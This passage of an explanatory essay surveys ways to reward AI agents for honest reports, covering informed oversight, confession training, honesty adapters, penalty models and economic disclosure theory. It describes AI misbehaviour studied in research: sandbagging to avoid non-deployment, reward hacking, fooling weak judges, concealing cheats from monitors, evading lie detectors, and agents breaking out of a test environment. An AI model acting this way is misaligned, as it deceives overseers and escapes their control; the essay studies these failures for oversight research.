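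An overseer's opinion of an essay, like a user's tastes, is something an agent can manipulate. Splitting the reward improves on the single sum because it gives the agent no incentive to mislead her through z. The agent could still mislead her out of habit, for example because it learned to write from people who describe their own work favourably. She is then relying on her opinion being hard to sway without deliberate effort. Experiments are needed to show how well a separate reward for honesty works in practice, and researchers have since run some with *confessions*, separate reports that earn reward only for honesty.

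### An overseer who remembers

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (2017), William Saunders accepts Christiano's diagnosis and changes the overseer. He writes that an agent that loses approval by explaining will either pick actions it can explain well, whether or not they are good, or pick actions that seem good and withhold the explanation. To avoid penalising disclosure, his overseer scores each action before she reads its explanation. She does remember all earlier explanations, though, and Info rewards only what she could not have worked out from them.

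In the essay example, the first plagiarised essay earns B = 0.9 because the overseer doesn't yet know about the copying. Disclosing the source raises the total to 0.9 + λ, so the agent does better by disclosing than by hiding it whenever λ is positive. The next time the agent plagiarises in the same way, the overseer recognises it and the essay earns only 0.1. Disclosure adds nothing because she already knows, so the agent does better by writing an original essay, which earns 0.6. In effect, the overseer rewards one bad essay in order to prevent more of them.

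This depends on the agent treating each essay as a separate episode and ignoring later rewards. Over ten essays, an agent that always hides its sources earns 10 × 0.9 = 9. An agent that discloses once and then writes nine original essays earns 0.9 + λ + 9 × 0.6 = 6.3 + λ. If the agent cared about its total reward, it would hide its sources unless λ was above 2.7. Saunders calls for separate episodes for this reason, and standard training can provide them, since the reward for one essay doesn't have to affect the credit for another.

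The explanations also have to *generalise*, which is much more demanding. If the agent discloses only the title of the book it copied, the overseer learns to recognise only that book. The agent can then copy a different one, disclose its title and collect 0.9 + λ again. In a library of 10¹⁸ books, it need never write an original essay. The overseer needs an explanation of the method, such as "I fetch a book and replace its words with synonyms", so that she can start to check which books the agent fetched. Saunders suggests that she could help by watching more closely for that class of tricks, or by searching a trace of the agent's computation for signs that tend to accompany them.

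Saunders lists three caveats. Training becomes much harder, because each type of explanation earns a high reward only once and may have to be better than before to generalise. The agent may also go through a period when it can carry out a deception but can't yet explain it well, leaving it misaligned without the overseer knowing. He hopes that such periods would end, so that the agent would become aligned in the long run if it could eventually explain every deceptive strategy. Finally, the method does nothing about deceptions that the agent can't explain in a general way. This last caveat seems the most serious, and it would apply to the security agent that recognised a risky rhythm of traffic but couldn't describe it.

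### Fines, and a small test

Saunders's "improbable oversight" is a proposal to punish rarely detected misconduct very heavily. In a version for explanations, the agent may attach a report to its action, and it receives the heavy penalty only if a different explanation would have made the action look worse. This punishes omissions directly instead of rewarding disclosures.

Such fines have odd effects on an agent that is unsure whether it has broken the rules. Saunders describes an agent choosing between writing about Shakespeare and writing about an obscure blog post. So much has been written about Shakespeare that the agent might repeat existing work by accident, so it picks the blog post, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable. The agent also has reason to prefer actions in which any faults would be hard to detect.

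The fine in Saunders's proposal is larger when plagiarism is less likely to be detected. A commenter pointed out that an agent might therefore plagiarise as blatantly as possible, to avoid a larger fine for accidentally matching some unknown book. Another commenter replied that the agent would do even better by handing in nothing, and that obvious plagiarism is a much better problem to have than a silent failure.

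Saunders, in *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, also designed a small experiment that would let researchers observe the basic conflict. The agent's task is to rewrite some data so that nobody can recover one sensitive fact from it, such as a patient's sex from a medical record. The overseer tries to recover the fact and rewards the agent when she fails. The designers give the agent a second goal of hiding the same fact in the data in a form that its own decoder can read. Saunders expected the agent to find a code that its decoder could read but the overseer couldn't.

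The decoder also serves as an explanation, because the overseer can run it to see exactly what the agent concealed. The agent gives the overseer a copy of the decoder and chooses how much random noise to add to it, so researchers can measure the agent's honesty by the amount of noise. A commenter on the toy model liked the idea but thought useful oversight would need further advances in transparency, since an overseer can't simply read a copy of a neural network.

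## Can an agent be trained to report honestly on what it did?

Language models' explanations often omit what actually influenced their answers. The usual test is to plant a hint in a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models write plausible step-by-step explanations that never mention the features of the prompt that influenced them. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* repeated the test on models that reason at length before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, as *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) recounts, and reinforcement learning on correct answers did not raise the figure above 28%. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the models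 also left reward hacks out of their reasoning, although nobody had trained them against a monitor.

More recent measurements are mixed. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026; "CoTs" are chains of thought, or visible reasoning) tested eleven models on hints they could decode only by solving a puzzle, such as a long multiplication. Unless told to conceal it, the models tended to write out how they decoded the hint, even when they could have done so silently. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes many unfaithful explanations found without planting any hints. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) looked at tasks where a model should stick to a source document. GPT-4o mostly departed from the source without mentioning it. Claude Sonnet more often wrote a responsible-looking argument for departing from it. A monitor would recognise this as a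 failure only if it had the original instruction.

The missing information often seems to be somewhere in the model. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin about probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers. Before the model had written any reasoning, a probe could predict whether it would use a hint, and did so as well as an AI monitor that read all the reasoning afterwards. So it makes sense to ask whether a separate reward could get the model to report such information.

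### Confessions

Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in December 2025. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method. After the model has answered a user, a system message asks it for a *confession*, a report in three parts:

- every instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have satisfied, including the implicit ones
- an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each of them
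- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

A separate reward model then scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. Completeness matters because a model can hide a lot without saying anything false, as researchers writing for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog point out in discussing lie detectors. The score trains only the confession and never changes the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission.

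OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That appears to be a share of all answers, including those with no misbehaviour, so the model would have left a higher share of its misbehaviour unconfessed.

Another language model judges the confession, and a model that can fool the judge of its answers can presumably fool this one too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, accept this but argue that honesty can still earn a higher reward. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a cheat passes 50% of the time. Training on the answer will favour the cheat. Suppose also that denying the cheat in the confession would fool the judge 50% of the time. If the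 model instead admits the cheat and points to the lines of code that did it, the judge only has to check those lines, and might verify the admission 90% of the time. The admission would then earn an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the denial.

If the judge credits an honest confession with probability h and a false one with probability f, honesty earns more reward on average whenever h > f, even if the judge is easy to fool.

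This argument is strongest for blatant cheating, where the model has plenty of evidence to offer. It is weaker when the agent can't prove its fault. The security agent that has learned to recognise a risky rhythm of traffic, but can't describe it, would have a low h. The argument is also weak when the judge would almost never catch a false denial. If an agent copies a novel from the library of 10¹⁸ books, and the judge finds the original only one time in a billion, then f is 0.999999999, and even a perfectly verifiable admission earns almost nothing extra. Barak and colleagues are also optimistic because the truth is easier to write than an elaborate lie, but that reason doesn't apply to a lie as simple as "I wrote this myself".

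### What confession training changed

OpenAI tested the argument by using a deliberately weak judge for both answers and confessions. The tasks asked for text with a fixed number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. In one example, the user asked for a letter from a chef that alternated sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its length. One sentence labelled 12 has 20 words in the published translation. But in its confession, the model reported that it had missed the word counts and added the labels.

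During training, the judge got worse at spotting answers that broke the rule, because the model had learned to fool it. But the model confessed more often, and by the end it admitted nearly 100% of its failures, even though the same weak judge had scored the confessions. This is good evidence that rewarding honesty can work even when the judge is too weak for rewarding good answers to work. However, this fault is very easy to check once someone points it out, since even a judge that counts poorly can count one sentence.

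Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because its confessions rarely reported misbehaviour falsely even before training. When the model had misbehaved, training made its confessions more likely to identify the behaviour and acknowledge that it broke a specific instruction, and less likely to express uncertainty.

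Results on one test seemed to get worse after training. The test measured *sandbagging*, which means doing badly on purpose, by telling the model that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. The trained model was less likely to give a full confession. In most of the failures, which were borderline, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay under the threshold. Barak and colleagues reasonably call this an *apparent* regression. Still, the motive, which an overseer can't check against a log, is what she would most want to know here, since she could find the wrong answers by marking the test.

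Confessions have a few advantages over visible reasoning. They work even when the model writes no reasoning before it answers, so they could remain useful if future models reason in ways people can't read. They also need no answer key, so OpenAI can include them in all of its reinforcement learning instead of only in safety exercises. But a model may honestly confess to everything the report asks about and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues found that a monitor was often worse at detecting what had influenced the model when it was given the confession instead of the reasoning, though in some cases the confession helped.

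### Honest reports about unchanged behaviour

Confessions resemble Christiano's split training signal, but in his scheme disclosing a copied source lowered the essay's score. With confessions, the judge scores the essay without reading the confession, so the copied essay still scores 0.9 and the agent earns a separate reward for confessing. Training on the essay's score therefore still favours copying, and the agent learns to plagiarise and honestly report it.

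OpenAI says confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it". In the word-count experiment, the confessions improved while the answers got worse.

If a confession lowered the reward for the answer, the model could gain by not confessing, and even under the split signal it might drift towards actions that it explains badly. Confessions avoid both pressures, and so protect honesty, by giving up the direct effect on behaviour.

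People can still act on a confession. A programmer who reads that her agent faked a test can throw the code away, and a developer who sees many such confessions can fix the test. Fixing the test changes the reward for future cheating without punishing the answer that led to the confession. So confessions could lead to better behaviour, but only when the people who read them can fix the fault.

### Did honesty improve?

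Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, liked the work but doubted that it showed an improvement in honesty. He pointed out that OpenAI's tests tempted the model to misbehave in its answer, but did not clearly tempt it to lie about this afterwards. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well without special training. Joglekar and colleagues had examined the trained model's failures to confess and found confusion or ambiguity, but no intentional omissions. Marks asked for the same analysis of the untrained model. Gabriel Wu, one of the confession researchers, ran it and again found no intentional omissions. Training can't have taught the model to stop hiding things if it wasn't hiding anything before.

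Marks first suggested that the model had simply learned to write confessions that the training judge scored highly. Wu and Boaz Barak replied that the tests used different tasks from the training and a different judge, which checked for one specific misbehaviour at a time. Marks accepted this and concluded that training had probably made the model more thorough, or otherwise better at writing confessions, without making it more honest. Wu thought this might be true but did not rule out that the model had also become more honest. He added that the training judge seemed to give higher scores to longer confessions, which contain more sentences that a later judge could count as an admission. On some tests, the trained model also confessed slightly more often to things it had not done.

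The word-count experiment is harder to explain away, because the model did learn to deceive a judge there. Wu argued that many ordinary training tasks create this kind of dishonesty, and that for most purposes a model's trying harder to find out whether it complied is close to honesty. But OpenAI had not repeated the experiment without confession training. Barak expected that the confession rate would have stayed flat without it. Marks suspected that the rate might have risen anyway, because in unpublished experiments on coding tasks he had not seen models become more likely to conceal their hacks as they learned to hack.

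*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* supports Marks's picture of current models. It describes models that oversell their work and cheat but act abashed when confronted. Asking for a confession is a formal way of confronting them, so it may work well now for a reason that has little to do with the reward. It would be more valuable to know whether confession training helps with a model that would otherwise lie in its confession.

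### Training models that do lie

Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Daniel Tan came closer to testing this in *Spilling the Beans* (2026). They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 770 short conversations built from 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. In each conversation, the model gives one of these answers, the user asks whether it was true, and the model replies honestly.

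The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective. In one task, it had to book flights for a group of visitors, with instructions to use only American Airlines, even though other flights were far cheaper, and to keep this objective confidential. Afterwards, an interrogator asked whether it had hidden goals. The original GPT-4.1 always denied it, and the trained model almost always admitted it. The F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives revealed with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

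This is a surprisingly large effect from training on a few hundred questions about subjects like biology. Li and colleagues looked for its cause by removing parts of the training. When they trained the model only on the admissions, and supplied the false answers without training it to produce them, most of the effect disappeared, and interrogating the model no longer recovered any details on any task. The model seems to need to learn to give false answers itself and then learn to admit to them. Training on false answers alone cut the accuracy of its admissions from 99% to 72%, so it created some dishonesty for the rest of the training to correct.

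In this experiment, a model that confesses also breaks an instruction. After training, the model followed system instructions over conflicting user requests 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this decline contributed to the result but was unlikely to be the main cause. The secret objectives also came from written instructions, and a model might find it harder to report a goal it had picked up during training. The trained model still carried out its secret objectives about as often as before, so, as with OpenAI's model, training improved its reports without improving its behaviour.

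Rowan Wang, Marks and others at Anthropic ran a broader comparison of methods for making models honest, using 32 models that researchers had made dishonest in various ways. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, the best method was to train models to respond honestly to prompts that encouraged deception, using data unrelated to the tests. This raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding suitable prompts raised it to 65%.

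Marks distinguishes two ways such training might work. It can correct a model's general tendency to lie, or it can create an *honest-only channel*, a marked part of the output where the model tells the truth even if it lies elsewhere. Confessions aim to create such a channel, but Anthropic's results favour general correction. Wang and colleagues trained models to be honest inside special tags, and in one version also trained them to lie outside the tags when answering the same questions. None of these attempts did better than making the whole model more honest and then adding the tags when asking questions, and the models told the same lies inside the tags as outside.

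Marks still expects that someone will make an honest-only channel work, since visible reasoning is already somewhat like one. Barak is cautiously optimistic because of OpenAI's results. The disagreement matters because the case for a separate reward depends on whether honesty in the report can be kept apart from whatever the main reward teaches.

Another problem is that some of the dishonest models Anthropic used to test honesty training may not have been lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that a model is lying only if it believes the opposite of what it says. A model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may just produce the words by reflex. *Did you lie?* surveyed seven families of models trained to misbehave and found only limited evidence of a hidden true belief in most of them. If some of Anthropic's models lacked such a belief, honesty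 training could not have got the truth out of them, and its success rate would look too low.

### A second personality

Dietz and colleagues try to keep the report separate from the answer by training an *adapter* for it, a small set of extra weights that they can switch on or off. The model answers with the adapter off. Then they switch it on and ask for a review of the answer, which ends in a verdict of pass or fail. Because the adapter can't affect the answer, they can make the reviewer as suspicious as they like without making the model less useful.

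The training data has to teach the reviewer to use information the model has instead of guessing from the text. To produce this data, the researchers gave a model the same task with and without an instruction that encouraged misbehaviour, such as telling it not to upset an essay's author. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was given both versions and wrote the reviews, so it had information that an outsider reading one answer would lack.

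They tested the method on a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit invented quirks in a reward system and to deny doing so. For example, it added countries' populations in brackets even when they were irrelevant.

| Reviewer | Bad answers caught | Good answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dishonest model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
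| The dishonest model, with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

Ordinary Llama, which had no inside knowledge, flagged nearly half of the bad answers as suspicious. It was also not trained as a reviewer, so the comparison overstates how much inside knowledge contributed to the remaining improvement. The written reviews are better evidence of inside knowledge. One review described the reward system's preference for mentions of populations, a quirk that appeared nowhere in the adapter's training data.

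Other results are less encouraging. The reviewer was poor at detecting made-up statistics unless it had been trained on that specific fault, perhaps because a model can invent a number without representing it as false. None of 30 attacks on the main model fooled the reviewer, but attacks on the reviewer itself succeeded after about four attempts on average. The best version of the method keeps the adapter on while the model rereads its answer, which changes the internal states that produced the answer. A version that left those states unchanged scored only 84.8% or 87.3%, depending on the training data.

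As with the extractors that describe a model's internal states, nobody trained the main model to win approval from someone who had read the adapter's reviews. The adapter can't influence an answer directly, but if developers rewarded answers based on its verdicts, the main model could learn to give answers that get favourable ones.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

All these methods need someone to decide whether a report is honest. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of that difficulty by asking a model to predict how it handles a type of request, such as one that encourages discrimination. Separately, the model receives a request of that type. The reward is high if the prediction fits what the model does. Training can change the prediction to match the behaviour, the behaviour to match the prediction, or both at once.

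In a simple test, the model learned to simulate 100 named, biased coins, each with its own probability of heads. It could produce realistic flips but could not state the probability for coins whose bias it had not been told. The researchers then rewarded it for stating probabilities that fitted its own flips, without supplying the true biases of the coins used for this practice. Its stated probabilities then matched its flips much better on coins it had never practised describing, with R², a measure of fit that is 1 at best, rising from 0.24 to 0.64.

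They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to state rules about which requests it would refuse. Another AI system, Gemini, read each rule and wrote requests that the model should refuse if the rule was accurate. The model refused 36% of such requests before training and 92% after its descriptions were trained to match its behaviour. Training the behaviour to match the descriptions instead cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 15% to 0.5%, though refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. Mixing the two kinds of training gave most of both benefits.

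This is one of the few methods here in which an explanation directly improves behaviour, because the agent has to follow the rule it states. But the behaviour is only as good as the rule. A model could consistently refuse everything, or follow a harmful rule and describe it accurately. Pres and colleagues also found that models drifted towards the rule "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour and so predicts little. They countered this by asking for specific conditions and by using a panel of AI judges with different ethical views, who would disagree about how to apply a vague rule. The reward still covers only behaviour that comes up in training. An agent that deletes the wrong directory once in a million tasks could have an excellent score even if its stated rule doesn't account for those deletions.

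*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) applies a related idea to visible reasoning, training it to contain as much information as possible about the model's eventual output. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model does not learn to evade a particular one. The method made behaviour easier to predict on three safety benchmarks and restored much of the information that other training had removed. Such repairs may be needed even if nobody penalises the reasoning, since *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that a badly specified task reward can make reasoning less useful to a monitor.

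### Paying for reports instead of punishing cheats

The obvious alternative to rewarding honesty is to punish the cheating that a monitor detects. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a simple model of training to work out when this removes cheating and when it only hides it. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, treats training as selection, in which behaviours that earn more reward than average become more common.

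In his model, only some tasks are solvable. The agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat and conceal it, or report that the task can't be solved. A finished task has a payoff of 1. Honest work on a solvable task reduces the agent's payoff by e, cheating reduces it by k, and concealing the cheating reduces it by a further c. The monitor detects open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with a lower probability d_K.

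The table below uses the invented values e = 0.1, k = c = 0.05, d_O = 0.9 and d_K = 0.1. In the last column, a correct report that a task is unsolvable earns r = 0.9.

| Action | No response to cheating | Detected cheating earns nothing | No cheating earns anything | Detected cheating earns nothing, and reports earn 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
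| Honest work, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| Correct report, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

If the developer does not respond to cheating, open cheating earns the most reward on every task. With the penalty, the agent returns to honest work on solvable tasks, where honest work earns 0.90, compared with 0.80 for cheating. On unsolvable tasks, honest work earns nothing, so the agent switches to concealed cheating. The monitor then raises far fewer alarms, and the developer may think that the penalty has worked.

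Concealment beats open cheating whenever it avoids more punishment than it costs:

d_O − d_K > c.

When this holds, the penalty removes cheating from unsolvable tasks only if

d_K > 1 − c − k.

With these numbers, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of *concealed* cheating. The agent may also be unsure which tasks it can solve. If it thinks there is a probability w that it can't solve a task, honest work earns (1 − w)(1 − e) on average, and concealed cheating earns more once w passes 0.11. Even slight doubt is therefore enough to make a capable agent cheat on a task it could have done.

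Experiments fit part of this picture. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that one training method could produce models that evaded a lie detector and deceived in over 85% of cases. The same method produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies, or if training kept the model close enough to its original behaviour. But penalties don't always make matters worse. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which models lost reward when a probe detected deception. In 21 of the 29 runs without a penalty, the model's code passed a visible test over 30 percentage points more often than it passed all the tests. This happened in only 13 of the 90 runs with the largest penalty. These runs did not measure the costs and beliefs in his model, and he says its application to real language models is untested.

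The cleanest solution is to make sure that cheating earns no reward, whether or not anyone detects it. For example, a developer can make test files read-only or score code on tests that the agent never sees. The agent then gains nothing by hiding what it did. But developers can fix only the flaws they know about.

Paying for honest reports is the other way out. If the developer checks a share σ of the reports and pays nothing for false ones, reporting beats concealed cheating when

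r[1 − σ(1 − w)] > 1 − d_K − c − k.

The right-hand side is the reward for concealed cheating, which is 0.80 in the example. When the agent is certain that a task is unsolvable, w = 1, so reporting this earns the full 0.9, more than cheating would. The developer has to reward "this can't be done" nearly as much as completing the task, because otherwise the agent could earn more by cheating and concealing it.

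In Hochberg's model, an agent makes such a report instead of cheating, so a large enough reward for reporting changes what it does. Rewarding a confession can't do this, because the agent has already collected the reward for cheating and keeps it. OpenAI has adopted a version of rewarding such reports. In July 2026, its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while working on tasks that included many they had never solved. OpenAI's expanded graders now reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task. The company also leaves the reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a sample, for fear that penalizing models would teach them to hide misbehaviour.

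An agent that is rewarded for reporting impossible tasks can cheat by calling a hard task impossible. In the example, the developer should check exactly 12.5% of reports. If she checks fewer, the agent starts to report tasks that it should have attempted, and if she checks more, it goes back to concealed cheating on tasks it is moderately unsure about. She can't calculate this share from the monitor's alarms, because it depends on how much cheating the monitor misses.

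The timing of the reward may also matter. Hochberg simulated a network that used the same weights for every kind of task. When he introduced the penalty and the reward for reports together, honest reports had not replaced concealed cheating by the end of training in about half of the runs with a basic training algorithm, and in all of the runs with the more widely used Adam. The network had learned on solvable tasks that reporting didn't increase its reward, and this seems to have carried over to the unsolvable ones. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented the problem in nearly all runs.

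## When does convincing the overseer require being right?

Rewarding confessions can work if the judge credits true reports more often than false ones. Economists have studied the more general question of what a reader can learn from a writer who gains by convincing her. Their answers from the early 1980s depend less on the writer's honesty than on what the reader can check.

### Claims that nobody can check

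*Cheap talk* is a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and the reader can't verify. An example is an agent telling a programmer that deleting a directory is "completely safe" when she has no way to look inside it.

Suppose this phrase gets her approval more often than any other message. An agent rewarded for approval will then attach it to every deletion, harmless or disastrous, and it will carry no information. If she works this out, she will ignore the phrase. Wolitzky (2024) gives the general result in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT. If the sender always prefers approval to refusal, no message is informative in *equilibrium*, a state in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

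Real overseers may be far from equilibrium. A programmer who has used the agent for a week may not have noticed that it calls everything safe. If so, she will approve too many actions, and if her approvals train the agent, they will reinforce its habit of saying so. When explanations are cheap talk, the better outcome is therefore that they are useless to her, because otherwise they mislead her.

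An explanation can convey more information if the two sides' preferences partly agree. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows some number, such as how good an action is, and whose preferred response differs somewhat from the reader's. In equilibrium, the sender reports only a range that contains the number. In the best equilibrium for both sides, the reader does better as their preferences become more similar.

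An example adapted from Wolitzky's lecture shows why the reports are so coarse. An action is worth 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, each equally likely, and the overseer's score is her best estimate of its worth. The agent does best when the score is 0.1875 too high. If she believed exact reports, an agent with a worthless action would claim 0.25, because that is closer than 0 to its ideal score of 0.1875. So she can't believe exact reports, but she can believe a report that only separates "worthless" from "not worthless". She scores the first as 0 and the second as 0.5, the average of the other three values. The agent with a worthless action then prefers a score of 0, which is closer to its ideal than 0.5 is.

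An agent rewarded purely for approval has no ideal score, since a higher one is always better. Even the coarse report then breaks down.

Comparisons are an exception. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller gains the same from either sale, so it has no reason to lie about which good is better. In the lecture's example, telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. Similarly, an agent that proposes two ways to free disk space might be believed about which is better, though not about whether either is good. But Wolitzky doubts that this result is robust. If the agent slightly prefers one option, perhaps because it takes fewer steps, that preference may determine which one it says is better.

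### Claims that cannot be false

Now suppose that the agent can stay silent but can't lie, because software checks every statement before the overseer reads it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) similarly analysed a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument at about the same time.

Suppose the agent's action is worth 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, each equally likely. The agent can attach a verified explanation that reveals the action's worth, or attach nothing. The overseer again scores the action at her best estimate of its worth.

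1. If the agent never explained anything, she would score an unexplained action at the average, 0.5. The agent would then gain by explaining whenever its action was worth 0.9.
2. That leaves the actions worth 0.5 and 0.1 unexplained, so she scores silence at 0.3. The agent now gains by explaining the action worth 0.5 too.
3. Only the worst action is left, so she scores silence at 0.1.

Milgrom proved that in his model the salesman always discloses everything relevant, because the buyer assumes that anything he leaves out is bad news. Economists call this *unravelling*.

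The score now equals the action's true worth in every case, so the agent can raise its score only by choosing a better action. Someone who wants to reward persuasive explanations would hope for this result, and it doesn't require the agent to be honest.

However, the overseer has to know when the agent is withholding something. As Milgrom points out, the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An overseer can rarely do that with an AI agent. The agent that copied a novel could truthfully report the novel's word count, themes and reading level, and the overseer wouldn't know that a call number was missing.

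The agent must also lose little by explaining. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* describes models in which unravelling can stop early because disclosure is costly. If explaining reduces the agent's reward by 0.3, explaining the action worth 0.5 leaves it with 0.2. If the agent leaves both that action and the worst one unexplained, it gets 0.3. A cautious overseer who demands long, laborious explanations may therefore get fewer of them.

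The overseer also needs time to read. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. The buyer knows this and allows for it, but she still misses a lot of information.

For example, suppose half of a coding agent's changes are sound. A sound change passes each of ten tests 90% of the time, and a faulty change passes each one 50% of the time. If the overseer picks three tests at random and all three pass, the change is 85% likely to be sound. If the agent sees all ten results and picks three passes to report, the change is only 51% likely to be sound, because a faulty change passes at least three of the ten tests 95% of the time. Both reports are true, and they may look identical.

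### When silence is normal

Unravelling can also fail because the agent sometimes has nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. One reason, as Smith explains it, is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

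In the example with three actions, suppose the agent has no explanation to offer half the time, whatever the action is worth. It explains the two better actions when it can and never explains the worst. The overseer then meets silence in two situations:

- The agent had nothing to disclose. This happens with probability 1/2, and the action is worth 0.5 on average.
- The agent had an explanation and withheld it because the action was the worst one. This happens with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and the action is worth 0.1.

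Her best estimate for an unexplained action is therefore

(1/2 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.1) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 0.4.

The agent still explains the action worth 0.5, since 0.5 is more than 0.4. But the worst action now scores 0.4 instead of 0.1. The overseer is right on average, because unexplained actions are worth 0.4 on average. But she underrates good actions that the agent couldn't explain, because she scores them as if they might be bad.

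This also weakens the incentive to act well. On average, the best action now earns 0.65 (0.9 when explained and 0.4 when not), while the worst earns 0.4. The gap between them has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.25. If good actions take more effort, the smaller gap may no longer be enough to make them worth choosing.

The problem gets worse as explanations become rarer. If the agent has nothing to disclose 10% of the time, silence scores 0.2, and if it has nothing to disclose 90% of the time, silence scores about 0.49. Overseers of coding agents are probably closer to the second case, because most commands need no explanation and an agent that justified every one would be tedious to oversee. When a command comes without an explanation, the overseer can't tell whether the agent withheld one or none was needed.

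The overseer could require an explanation every time, but the agent could then write "nothing to report", which is cheap talk again if she can't check it.

An agent may also be able to avoid learning anything it would want to withhold. If it never runs the tests, it can truthfully report that it knows of no failures.

Even an overseer who sees every result is at a disadvantage if the agent designs the tests. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case but must report everything the investigation finds. To put their example in terms of code, suppose 30% of an agent's changes are correct, and the overseer approves any change that is at least 50% likely to be correct. With no tests, she rejects them all. The agent then designs a test that every correct change passes, along with 3/7 of the faulty ones. The share of changes that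 pass is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and half of those are correct, so she approves them even though she knows exactly how the test works and reasons correctly. She ends up approving 60% of the changes, twice as many as she would with a perfect test.

### Explanations that only a true claim can have

The obvious response is for the overseer to choose the checks herself. Computer scientists who work on proof systems have studied in great detail what this can achieve.

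The simplest case is a *certificate*, a text that a limited checker can verify and that exists only if the claim is true. Suppose an agent claims that 8,051 is not a prime number. It can give the factors 83 and 97, and the overseer can confirm the claim with one multiplication. If the agent makes the same claim about 8,053, which is prime, no explanation will pass her check, however well written. Similarly, a claim that a text was copied from a novel can be certified by the novel's call number, and a claim that a Sudoku can be solved by its full solution.

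Proof systems have two guarantees. *Soundness* means that the checker rarely accepts a false claim, whatever its defender writes. *Completeness* means that the checker usually accepts a true claim if its defender is honest. A checker can be sound simply by rejecting everything, or complete simply by accepting everything. When it is both sound and complete, an agent rewarded for acceptance earns much more by being right than by being wrong.

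Many true claims have no short certificate, or none that anyone knows how to find. An *interactive proof*, which Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues formalised in the 1980s, extends the idea of a certificate by letting the checker ask questions. The defender, or *prover*, may have unlimited computing power, while the checker, or *verifier*, has little. But the verifier can choose its questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for them.

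A test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 shows how useful random questions can be. An agent claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. Instead of redoing the multiplication, the verifier picks a random list t of zeros and ones and computes A(Bt) and Ct. If the claim is true, the two results always match. If even one entry of C is wrong, they differ for at least half of the possible lists, because whenever a list misses the error, switching the entry of t that multiplies the wrong entry of C reveals it. For tables with a thousand rows and columns, five such tests take about 30 million steps, while the full multiplication takes about two billion by the usual method.

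A computer can also check the proof line by line, using a program called a proof assistant, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Barring bugs in the program, an agent can convince it only with a valid proof, so it is safe to reward the agent for doing so.

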